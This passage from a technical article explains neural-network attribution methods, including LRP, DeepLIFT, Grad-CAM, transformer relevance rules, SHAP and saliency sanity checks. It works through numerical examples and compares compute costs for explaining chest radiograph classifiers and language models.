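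The gamma rule also reduces noise. Under the gradient, a ReLU passes back the full signal when z is slightly above 0 and nothing when z is slightly below. The gamma rule instead multiplies the signal by z / (z + γP), where P is the sum of the positive products. With γ = 1 and P = 4, this factor is 0.43 at z = 3 and 0.0025 at z = 0.01, so the signal fades out gradually as the unit approaches its threshold. Samek and colleagues call this a smooth variant of the chain rule, similar in purpose to SmoothGrad but needing only one backward pass. They recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers and other rules, such as epsilon, elsewhere, so an "LRP map" may come from any of several combinations of rules.

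Biases also receive relevance. Bach and colleagues treated a bias as an extra input with activation 1, so relevance assigned to it counts as conserved even though it never reaches the pixels. In the example network at (1, 0.5), the ReLU returns 0, so the bias of 1 accounts for the whole output and receives all the relevance. The ReLU and both inputs receive 0, which is no better than the plain gradient.

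A hospital or company that wants to use the method should also check its legal status. The documentation of LXT, a software library for LRP, states that the technique is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from the same 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues as the saturation example, explains the difference between a network's output on an input and its output on a baseline, rather than the output itself. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, which they call the reference, and records how much each unit's activation differs. The backward pass then divides the difference in output among the differences in the inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions to add up to the difference in output. They call this property summation-to-delta, and it is the same as completeness.

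At a ReLU, the method's Rescale rule replaces the derivative with a ratio, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the example network:

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (1, 0.5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number entering the ReLU | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Number leaving the ReLU | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output f | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio is −1 / −1.5 = 2/3. Each input reaches the ReLU through a weight of −1, and the ReLU reaches the output through another weight of −1, so the two signs cancel. The scores are 1 · 2/3 = 2/3 for x₁ and 0.5 · 2/3 = 1/3 for x₂, which sum to 1. The output's bias gets no score because it is the same in both runs.

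Integrated gradients gives the same scores here. Ancona and colleagues explain that the two methods resemble each other because both average derivatives. Integrated gradients averages the derivative of the whole network along a line, while DeepLIFT averages the derivative of each nonlinearity separately. Their scores can differ because a product of averages generally differs from the average of a product. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, especially for simple models.

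The Rescale rule can still treat inputs unequally. When min(x₁, x₂) is written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the rule gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 3), as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. In this example it gives each input 1/2, the same result as averaging over the possible orders in which the inputs change.

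Completeness holds for the Rescale rule in networks that only take weighted sums and apply functions such as ReLU to single numbers. It can fail when a network multiplies two signals. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1) the output is 1, but with a baseline of zeros, their version of DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients with the same baseline gives 3/4 and 1/4, which sum to 1. Transformers multiply signals in every attention layer, so this failure is common in current models.

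### The same calculation with a different derivative

Ancona and colleagues showed that epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT can both run as ordinary backpropagation with a substitute for the derivative of each nonlinearity. If the nonlinearity turns z into f(z), and z′ is its input under the baseline, the substitutes are:

| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Value in the example | Multiply the result by |
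|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | 0 | xᵢ |
| Epsilon-LRP | f(z) / z | 0 / −0.5 = 0 | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) | 2/3 | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as its derivative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, epsilon-LRP with a negligible ε is therefore equivalent to gradient times input and likewise fails to account for saturation. Any advantage of LRP on such a network must come from its other rules.

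The substitute, f(z)/z, can also be far larger than the derivative when z is near 0. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that returns 0.5 when its input is 0, has a derivative of about 0.25 at z = 0.01, but f(z)/z there is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with nonlinearities that are nonzero at 0, because a few features received most of the score.

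### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced, avoids the early layers altogether. It works for convolutional networks that end in a particular way, including CheXNet, whose heatmaps are class activation maps. The last convolutional layer produces K channels, each a grid of H by W numbers. Write Aₖ(u, v) for the value of channel k at position (u, v). The network averages each channel over the grid (global average pooling) and then takes a weighted sum of the averages:

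S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/HW) · Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u, v) + b

The class activation map applies the same weights at each position, without averaging:

M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(u, v)

Summing M over the grid and comparing the result with the formula for S gives:

Σᵤᵥ M(u, v) = HW · (S − b)

The map therefore shows the terms that make up the score, each at its position in the grid. The average cell value plus the bias equals the score, so if the grid is 10 by 10, the score is 2 and the bias is −1, the cells average 3 and sum to 300. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) concludes that such a map is not an independent measurement of the decision. A radiologist who sees a high pneumonia score and then a strongly coloured map has not obtained a second piece of evidence for pneumonia, because the map adds only the location of the evidence in the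 grid.

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, extends the idea to other convolutional networks. It runs the backward pass only as far as the chosen convolutional layer, averages the derivatives of S over each channel's grid, and uses these averages as the channel weights:

αₖ = (1/HW) · Σᵤᵥ ∂S/∂Aₖ(u, v)

Grad-CAM(u, v) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(u, v))

With global average pooling and a linear last layer, every derivative equals wₖ/HW, so αₖ does too. Grad-CAM is then the positive part of the class activation map divided by HW. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs. After rescaling, the two maps agreed to within 0.00002, and their highest value was about 31. In networks that end differently, the derivatives vary between positions. Averaging them discards that variation, and the link to the class score no longer holds.

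The final ReLU removes evidence against the class. If the positive cells in the example above sum to 500 and the negative ones to −200, the map shows only the 500. Software also commonly scales each map to its own maximum, so a radiograph with weak evidence can look as red as one with strong evidence. The viewer can't recover the score from the colours, even though the map determined it before these two steps.

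These maps are coarse because they are computed on a coarse grid. DenseNet-121, the design behind CheXNet, halves the width and height of the image five times, so a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels becomes a grid of 10 by 10. The map therefore has only 100 values, which software interpolates over 102,400 pixels. On a film about 40 cm wide, one cell spans about 4 cm, so the smooth edge of a red patch reveals little about the outline of a nodule 1 cm across. A cell's value can also depend on pixels well outside its own 32 by 32 block, because each convolution mixes neighbouring positions. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to add detail by multiplying the map by a guided-backpropagation map, but the added detail has the same problems as that method.

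Grad-CAM suits vision transformers less well. Many of them compute the class score from a single extra token instead of a pooled grid, so the map has no exact relation to the score. Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the 400 image patches in the last block of such a model and got maps with nearly the same values inside and outside the chest. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same near-uniform response on EfficientViT, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. On that model, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the object less often than a randomly placed point would.

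### Why attention and layer normalisation break conservation

In an attention layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well one token's query matches every token's key. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

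An attention layer's output depends on the input tokens twice, through the values and through the attention weights. Gradient times input counts this kind of dependence twice. For example, if y = a · b with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6. The derivative is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so a scores 3 · 2 = 6 and b scores 2 · 3 = 6, for a total of 12. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the error for a whole attention layer. Under simplifying assumptions, the total relevance changes by an amount that depends on the covariance between the match scores and the tokens. The covariance is rarely zero, since the network computes the match scores from the tokens. Some attention layers therefore count too much in the explanation and others too little.

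Layer normalisation causes a larger error. It subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε added for stability. Doubling all the activations therefore leaves the result almost unchanged. The sum of gradient times input measures how fast the output changes as all the activations grow in proportion, so it is almost zero. Ali and colleagues give the fraction of relevance that survives as 1 − Var/(ε + Var), which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001. Individual scores can still be large, but they cancel, and their sum no longer reflects the prediction.

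### Rules for transformers

Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Each layer is then a fixed weighted sum, to which the epsilon rule applies. Later papers call this CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Queries and keys receive no relevance, so the map explains the prediction given the attention pattern but doesn't explain the pattern itself. For example, if the word "no" in a radiology report mattered only because it changed how much the model attended to "pneumothorax", it would receive no relevance.

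Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, include the attention weights. When the network multiplies two numbers, their rule gives each factor half of the relevance, so a and b in the example get 3 each and the total is 6. Normalisation layers pass relevance through unchanged. For the softmax, with match scores zᵢ, resulting weights sᵢ and incoming relevance R′ᵢ, the rule is:

Rᵢ = zᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

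Suppose two tokens both have a match score of 1, so that each gets a weight of 0.5, and the incoming relevance is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The rule gives them 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0 instead of 1. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a hidden bias, because a softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are 0. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), Arras, Puri and colleagues accept this justification but state that the step does not conserve relevance between the softmax's inputs and outputs.

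Achtibat and colleagues scored each method by removing the most relevant parts of the input first, then the least relevant first, and measuring the difference in how the output changed. For next-word prediction with the language model LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and gradient times input 0.18. On a vision transformer, CP-LRP with the epsilon rule scored 2.53. Switching its linear layers to the gamma rule raised this to 6.06, and AttnLRP, also with the gamma rule, reached 6.19. For images, nearly all the improvement therefore came from the older gamma rule rather than the new treatment of attention. The researchers used the gamma rule only for vision transformers because they saw no comparable noise in language models.

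The attributions from the equal split depend on how the software computes a product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the software first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies by x₃, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it starts with x₂x₃, they get 12, 6 and 6. Treating the product as a single step with three factors would give 8 each. The function is the same in all three cases, so the rule violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients.

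You and colleagues also compared both transformer methods with leave-one-out (occlusion of one token at a time) on sentiment classification with the language model BERT. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, and holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers. The removal tests by Achtibat and colleagues ranked the two methods in the opposite order. Leave-one-out is not a perfect standard either, because in the product above it assigns 24 to each factor, and these attributions add up to 72 when the output is only 24.

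The ranking of methods also varies with the model. Arras and colleagues had language models choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, then checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was in 88% of cases with AttnLRP, 69% with constant attention weights and 37% with gradient times input, compared with 24% for random scores. For GPT2-small, constant attention weights scored 74% and AttnLRP 71%, while ALTI-Logit, which uses a second forward pass instead of a backward pass, scored highest at 87%. The researchers could not explain the difference between the model families. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb form does so by using the subject.

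### Freezing parts of the network

None of these rules requires a hand-written backward pass. Deep-learning libraries let a programmer mark a quantity as constant, so that the forward pass uses its value but the backward pass does not differentiate it. For CP-LRP, Ali and colleagues mark the attention weights and the standard deviations as constant, which leaves the prediction unchanged, and then compute gradient times input.

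Arras and colleagues found a similar trick for AttnLRP. They replace each product a · b with the sum of two halves, 0.5 · a · b + 0.5 · a · b, and mark the second half as constant. With a = 2 and b = 3, the forward pass still returns 6, but the derivative with respect to a falls from 3 to 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by a gives 3, half of the relevance. The softmax rule needs no change because it already equals gradient times input at that layer. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

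Because of this equivalence, the scores are exact gradient-times-input scores for an altered network that gives the same output as the real one for this patient but responds differently to changes in its input. A high score for a token therefore doesn't guarantee that removing it would change the real network's output by a similar amount. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses LRP in this gradient-like sense to estimate which past measurements affect a transformer's forecasts. It averages the size of the scores over many samples, so it doesn't rely on any single explanation.

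### Newer rules and newer architectures

Holding attention weights constant remains common. *Playing the Network Backward* does this while recasting the alpha-beta rule as a game between two players who trace routes back through the network. The user sets a "temperature", and raising it spreads relevance across more routes instead of concentrating it on the strongest. This lets the user sharpen or blur a map without changing the network. In tests of plausibility on a vision transformer, one version located objects better than all the methods it was compared with. Its localisation score fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when it used the full gradient through the attention block instead.

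*Revisiting LRP* identifies another way relevance is lost. A transformer needs information about each token's position in the sequence, and often adds it to the vector that represents the token. Earlier LRP rules ignored this positional information, which breaks conservation and hides any part of the prediction that depends on word order or the position of an image patch.

Attributions for long inputs are hard to interpret without a specific question, because they assign a score to each of thousands of tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP to explain the difference between the scores of a wrong token and a correct alternative, which removes whatever supports both equally. The paper applies this method to language model failures, including some on tasks with inputs averaging about 12,000 tokens. The attributions were informative for only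 some of the failures.

Each new type of layer can require a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches its rules to the elementary operations that a deep-learning library records during the forward pass, so the rules do not depend on how a model arranges its layers. Nishankar and colleagues follow a similar strategy for vision transformers that shrink the image grid in stages or restrict attention to small windows. They sort these models' operations into four types, each with one rule that conserves relevance: weighted sums, products of two signals, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement of tokens. State-space models, which mix tokens by a different mechanism, would need a fifth rule.

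Without suitable rules, the failure can be hard to notice. When Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five such models, using raw gradients wherever it had no rule, the total relevance either dropped to exactly zero in the deeper layers or grew several times over. The maps still located objects well, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point. Their own method placed that point inside the object 97% of the time on EfficientViT, against 55% for competing methods. But they found that a fixed blob in the centre, the same for every image, came close to a perfect score on datasets of large, centred objects.

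## Why is backpropagation cheap, and what do the alternatives cost?

Occluding a 320-by-320-pixel radiograph one pixel at a time takes 102,400 forward passes, while one backward pass computes the derivatives for every pixel. The backward pass takes little compute because the derivatives share most of their arithmetic, and it does the shared part only once.

### Reverse-mode differentiation

A forward pass is a long list of elementary operations, like additions, multiplications and ReLUs, each of which uses inputs or earlier results. Reverse-mode differentiation, the general technique behind backpropagation, works through this list backwards. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, illustrates the technique with a product of n numbers. For 2, 3, 4 and 5, the forward pass takes three multiplications: a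 = x₁ · x₂ = 6, then b = a · x₃ = 24, then f = b · x₄ = 120.

The backward pass starts with 1, the derivative of f with respect to itself. At each multiplication, a factor gets the incoming derivative times the other factor:

| Operation | Incoming derivative | First factor gets | Second factor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = b · x₄ | 1 | b: 1 · 5 = 5 | x₄: 1 · 24 = 24 |
| b = a · x₃ | 5 | a: 5 · 4 = 20 | x₃: 5 · 6 = 30 |
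| a = x₁ · x₂ | 20 | x₁: 20 · 3 = 60 | x₂: 20 · 2 = 40 |

The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ both contain the product 4 · 5 = 20, and the backward pass computes it once for both. The saving grows with the number of inputs. For a product of 1,000 numbers, the forward pass takes 999 multiplications and the backward pass another 1,998. Computing the 1,000 derivatives one by one would take 998,000.

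The same argument works for any program made of simple operations. The backward pass visits each link between an operation and one of its arguments once, doing one multiplication and one addition each time. An operation with two arguments therefore takes one step forward and at most four steps back. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) uses this count to prove that computing a network's output and its whole gradient together takes at most five times as many steps as computing the output alone, however many inputs there are. This proof covers ReLU and max pooling, while the original theorem, which *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018) credits to Baur and Strassen (1983) and Griewank (1989), covers smooth functions. Some accounts give the factor as 3, and Gasnikov and colleagues explain that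 Baur and Strassen counted only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant.

Five is an upper limit, and in practice engineers usually count a backward pass as about two forward passes. Each weight in a layer requires one multiplication in the forward pass and, during training, two in the backward pass, one to pass the signal to the layer below and one to compute the weight's own derivative. An attribution map doesn't need the weight's derivative, so its backward pass can take an amount of computation closer to that of one forward pass.

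This efficiency is limited to first derivatives of a single output. Second derivatives would show how each pair of pixels interacts, but according to Gasnikov and colleagues, computing all of them takes n times as much computation as the function itself. The derivatives can also be wrong at isolated points. ReLU has no slope at exactly 0, so software usually substitutes 0. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation returns 0 at x = 0. Such points are too rare to matter much for attribution.

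### The cost of explaining one radiograph

The table below shows the compute needed to explain one class score for a 320-pixel radiograph, in forward-pass equivalents, counting a backward pass as two. The image size and the settings for expected gradients and LIME come from Chapagai and colleagues. The 50 steps used for integrated gradients are within the usual range.

| Method | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
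| Class activation map | 1 forward | 1 |
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | about 3 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | about 4 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | about 150 |
| Expected gradients, 100 samples | 100 forward, 100 backward | about 300 |
| Occlusion of 400 patches | 400 forward | 400 |
| LIME, 1,000 perturbations | 1,000 forward | 1,000 |
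| Occlusion of every pixel | 102,400 forward | 102,400 |

If a forward pass takes 0.01 seconds, the gradient takes 0.03 seconds, integrated gradients 1.5 seconds, LIME 10 seconds and pixel-by-pixel occlusion 17 minutes. According to *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, occluding every pixel can take several hours per image. A graphics processor can run many passes in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

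LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a perturbation-based method that changes many features at once. Given an image, LIME first divides it into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then hides random combinations of superpixels, records the class score each time, and fits a linear model that uses the visibility of each superpixel to predict the score. Combinations that hide less of the image count for more in the fit. Each superpixel's weight in the linear model is its attribution.

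A thousand forward passes per image is practical for one patient but not for a large study. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional classifier flagged at least one finding on 4,779 radiographs from the hospital where they trained it. They ran LIME and expected gradients on only 500 of these because the methods require so much computation. Running LIME on all of them would have taken at least 4.8 million forward passes.

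How much compute backpropagation saves depends heavily on what counts as a feature. Occluding every pixel takes about 34,000 times as much compute as the gradient, but occluding 400 patches takes only about 130 times as much, and less than three times as much as integrated gradients. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, there are only 100 to occlude, and occlusion takes less compute than integrated gradients. For a model that uses 20 laboratory values, occlusion takes 20 forward passes, so there is little reason to choose a method for its speed. A radiologist thinks in terms of regions such as the left lower lobe rather than single pixels, and occluding a dozen such regions takes about as much compute as four gradients.

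### Shapley values

Occlusion can miss features that substitute for one another, as the saturation example showed. The network in that example, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), outputs 1 at the input (1, 0.5). Replacing x₁ with its baseline value of 0 lowers the output to 0.5, and doing the same to x₂ leaves it at 1. Occlusion therefore gives scores of 0.5 and 0, which account for only half of the output.

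Shapley values avoid this by measuring a feature's effect in every possible context. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earn it together. In a neural network, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. The Shapley value of feature i, as *Verified SHAP* (2026) defines it, is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

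S runs over every set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. With a fixed baseline, the absent features take their baseline values. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore the average change in output when i is added, over every order in which the features could be added.

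The example network has four sets of features:

| Features present | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ only | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Both | (1, 0.5) | 1 |

If x₁ arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1. If it arrives second, it raises it from 0.5 to 1. For x₂, the changes are 0.5 and 0. Each order has a weight of 1/2:

φ₁ = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75

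φ₂ = ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0 = 0.25

The scores sum to 1, so they are complete. Integrated gradients is also complete for this input, but its scores are 2/3 and 1/3. The scores differ because integrated gradients raises both features together, while the Shapley calculation switches each one on in a single step.

The network has to run 2ⁿ times for n features, so two features require four runs. At a hundredth of a second per run, 10 laboratory values take 1,024 runs, or about 10 seconds. Twenty take about a million runs, or three hours, and 30 take about a billion, or four months. For 400 image patches, the number of runs has 121 digits.

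No known algorithm avoids this growth in general. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to machine-learning models and usually replaces absent features with values drawn from real data. *Verified SHAP* reports that computing SHAP values exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, a task for which no known method stays fast as the puzzle grows. According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), this is true even for a network with a single hidden layer whose values are all +1 or −1. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact computation is also intractable for ReLU networks when absent features are replaced with a fixed baseline.

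*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that when features are statistically independent, SHAP values are as hard to compute as the model's average output. Computing that average can be intractable even for a model as simple as logistic regression, because the last step turns a linear score into a probability. For the score itself, a feature contributes its weight times its difference from its average, regardless of the order in which features are added, so each exact SHAP value takes one multiplication. These results concern exact values in the worst case and do not rule out good approximations.

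### Sampling and trained explainers

The simplest approximation samples random orders of the features. For each order, the software starts from the baseline, switches on the features one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. This takes about one forward pass per feature, so 100 orders of 400 patches take about 40,000 passes. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* calls this slower than all the other methods it covers and impractical in its original form.

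The scores also vary slightly between runs for the same patient, so features with similar scores can swap ranks. In the example network, x₁ contributes 1 in half the orders and 0.5 in the other half, so an average over 100 random orders typically differs from the true value of 0.75 by about 0.025. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in Lundberg and Lee's paper, samples sets of features instead of orders. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs, but it gives a set with k of the n features present this weight:

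(n − 1) / ( C(n, k) · k · (n − k) )

C(n, k) is the number of sets of size k. With four features, a set of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a set of two has a weight of 1/8. Sets that are nearly empty or nearly full get more weight because they isolate the effect of a single feature. The fit must match the output exactly when no features are present and when all of them are. If the software uses every possible set, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values. In the example network, φ₁ + φ₂ must equal 1, while φ₁ should be close to 1 and φ₂ close to 0.5. The best fit is φ₁ = 0.75 and φ₂ = 0.25.

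For n patches, the SHAP software library samples 2n + 2,048 sets of patches by default, which is 2,848 sets for 400 patches. If it fills in the missing patches from 50 other radiographs and averages the outputs, it needs 142,400 forward passes, more than occluding each pixel in turn.

Researchers therefore often use backpropagation to approximate SHAP values for images. Chapagai and colleagues made their SHAP maps with expected gradients, an average of integrated gradients, so the scores may not match exact Shapley values. Readers can't tell from the label "SHAP" on a heatmap which calculation produced the colours.

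With a trained explainer, most of the computation happens in advance, during training. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second neural network to predict the Shapley values of the first. At each training step, the software hides a random set of an image's features and runs the classifier on the rest. It then adjusts the explainer to bring the sum of its scores for the visible features closer to the difference between this output and the output with every feature hidden. The software draws the random sets according to KernelSHAP's weights, so the explainer learns to approximate Shapley values without needing exact ones for training. After training, one forward pass through the explainer gives all the scores for a new image.

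Whether this saves computation depends on how many explanations a hospital needs. Suppose training uses 50,000 radiographs, 32 random sets for each, and 20 rounds through the data. That takes 32 million passes through the classifier, as much computation as about 213,000 explanations by integrated gradients. A new version of the classifier would need a new or retrained explainer. Because the explainer predicts the scores, they may also be less accurate for images unlike those in the training set, such as radiographs from another hospital.

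### Memory and the number of outputs

Two methods with the same number of passes can differ greatly in how much memory they need. During a forward pass, software can discard most results as soon as the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs many of them again. In the product of four numbers, for example, the backward pass used the intermediate result a = 6 to compute the derivative for x₃. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) notes that a program must either store such values or recompute them. Gasnikov and colleagues describe this as the bottleneck in training large networks.

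Checkpointing stores some layers' results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In a chain of 100 layers, the software might store the results of every tenth layer and recompute the others in blocks of ten. It then holds about 20 layers' results at a time instead of 100, but requires roughly one extra forward pass.

The number of outputs also matters, because each one needs its own backward pass. The classifiers of Chapagai and colleagues score 14 findings. Gradient maps for all 14 take one forward and 14 backward passes, or about 29 forward-pass equivalents. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes about 1,450. Occluding 400 patches still takes only 400 forward passes, since each one returns all 14 scores. If a radiologist wants a map for every finding, patch occlusion therefore uses less than a third of the compute of integrated gradients. Class activation maps still use the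 least, because one forward pass is enough for all 14.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a model reads a patient record of 1,000 tokens and writes a summary of 300. Explaining one summary token takes the compute of about 3 forward passes using gradients, and 1,000 when removing one input token at a time. Explaining all 300 takes about 601 using gradients but still 1,000 using removal, because each pass over the record and the finished summary gives the scores of every summary token.

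### Faster attribution for language models

Researchers often want to know how a language model's internal parts, as well as the input words, contributed to an answer. The standard test is activation patching, which overwrites one part, such as an attention head or a single unit, and records how the output changes. It is a form of occlusion inside the network and takes one forward pass per part. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) replaces all these passes with one forward and one backward pass.

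The method stores the activations during the forward pass. The backward pass starts from the vector that the model uses to score the chosen output token and carries it back through the layers, treating each layer as a fixed linear operation. The score of any part of the model is the dot product of its stored output and the vector that reaches it, so scoring more parts adds almost no work.

The researchers timed the method on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These are their totals for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions:

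| Method | Short factual prompts | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 14.9 seconds | 5,371 seconds |
| DePass, an earlier fast method | 14.9 seconds | 5,452 seconds |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 5.0 seconds | 129 seconds |

Across the four models, the new method was about 3 times faster than patching on the short prompts and 42 to 61 times faster on the passages. Longer inputs contain more tokens to score, so patching needs more runs. The new method's scores only approximate those of patching, and in one comparison the two methods agreed on 14 of the 20 most important attention heads.

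Peak memory for Llama-3.1-8B on the passages was 17.5 gigabytes, compared with 15.6 for patching. The model's parameters take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they probably account for most of both figures. Jantsch and colleagues warn that storing activations still takes a lot of memory for very large models and very long inputs.

Tan and colleagues need many targets because they build graphs that trace how relevance flows between tokens from one layer to another. One backward pass gives the relevance of every token at every layer, but tracing where a token's relevance came from takes a separate backward pass for that token. To handle this extra computation, their software makes several copies of the input, assigns each a different target, and processes them together.

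On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, processing 16 targets at once instead of one cut the time for a 63-token prompt from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds. For a 1,508-token prompt, processing eight at once cut the time only from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds, while processing 16 took 3.5 seconds and raised memory use from 89 to 1,290 megabytes. Run time depended more on prompt length than on model size. With eight targets at once, doubling the prompt from 754 to 1,508 tokens made an 8-billion-parameter model take 4.4 times as long. At 1,508 tokens, that model took only 5.5 times as long as the 0.6-billion-parameter model, despite having 13 times as many parameters.

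### Access to the weights

A backward pass requires the network's weights and the full list of operations in its forward pass. A hospital that sends scans to a vendor's server and receives a probability has neither. Gasnikov and colleagues make the same point about commercial simulation software, where there is no computational graph for a backward pass to follow. The vendor can run the backward pass and return an attribution map with the probability, but the hospital must then trust the vendor's choice of method and baseline.

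Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs, so the hospital can run them itself if the vendor accepts altered images. Each forward pass becomes a paid request over a network, and 1,000 requests per patient may be slow or expensive. Rounding can also hide small effects. If the server reports whole percentages, and covering a patch of the image lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 88.4% to 87.6%, the hospital sees no change because both round to 88%.

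## Do the scores reflect what the network computes?

Researchers can test two requirements of faithful attribution maps without knowing the correct explanation. If two networks compute different things from the same radiograph, their maps should differ. Changing a region that a map marks as important should also change the class score.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the first requirement on a trained image classifier. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then did the same to each layer below it in turn until no learned weights remained. At each stage they computed the map for the same image and measured its similarity to the original map. A method passes if its maps change substantially.

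Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps to show more detail. The maps from both failed methods stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

When the researchers ranked pixels by their signed scores from integrated gradients or gradient times input, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The absolute values stayed much more similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so parts of the photograph remain visible even when the gradient is no longer meaningful.

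In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which they could do only by memorising them. If shuffling the diagnoses among a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit's shape remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate ones.

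### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out what guided backpropagation computes in a network with random weights. Their simplest network has one layer of small convolutional filters, a ReLU and a final layer that produces the class scores. A filter w is active on an image patch y if the weighted sum w·y is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters that have a positive weight in the class score.

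Random filters point in every direction, but the active ones all lean towards the patch. In the average, their other components cancel. If the filter weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation c, the average is:

E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

The term 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for an active filter and 0 otherwise, and ‖y‖ is the length of y. The result is a rescaled copy of the patch, and the copies of all the patches together approximately reproduce the image. The calculation uses neither the class nor anything the network has learned. The plain gradient also adds up active filters, but some of their weights towards the class score are positive and others negative, so the copies cancel and leave noise, which is the correct result for a network that has learned nothing.

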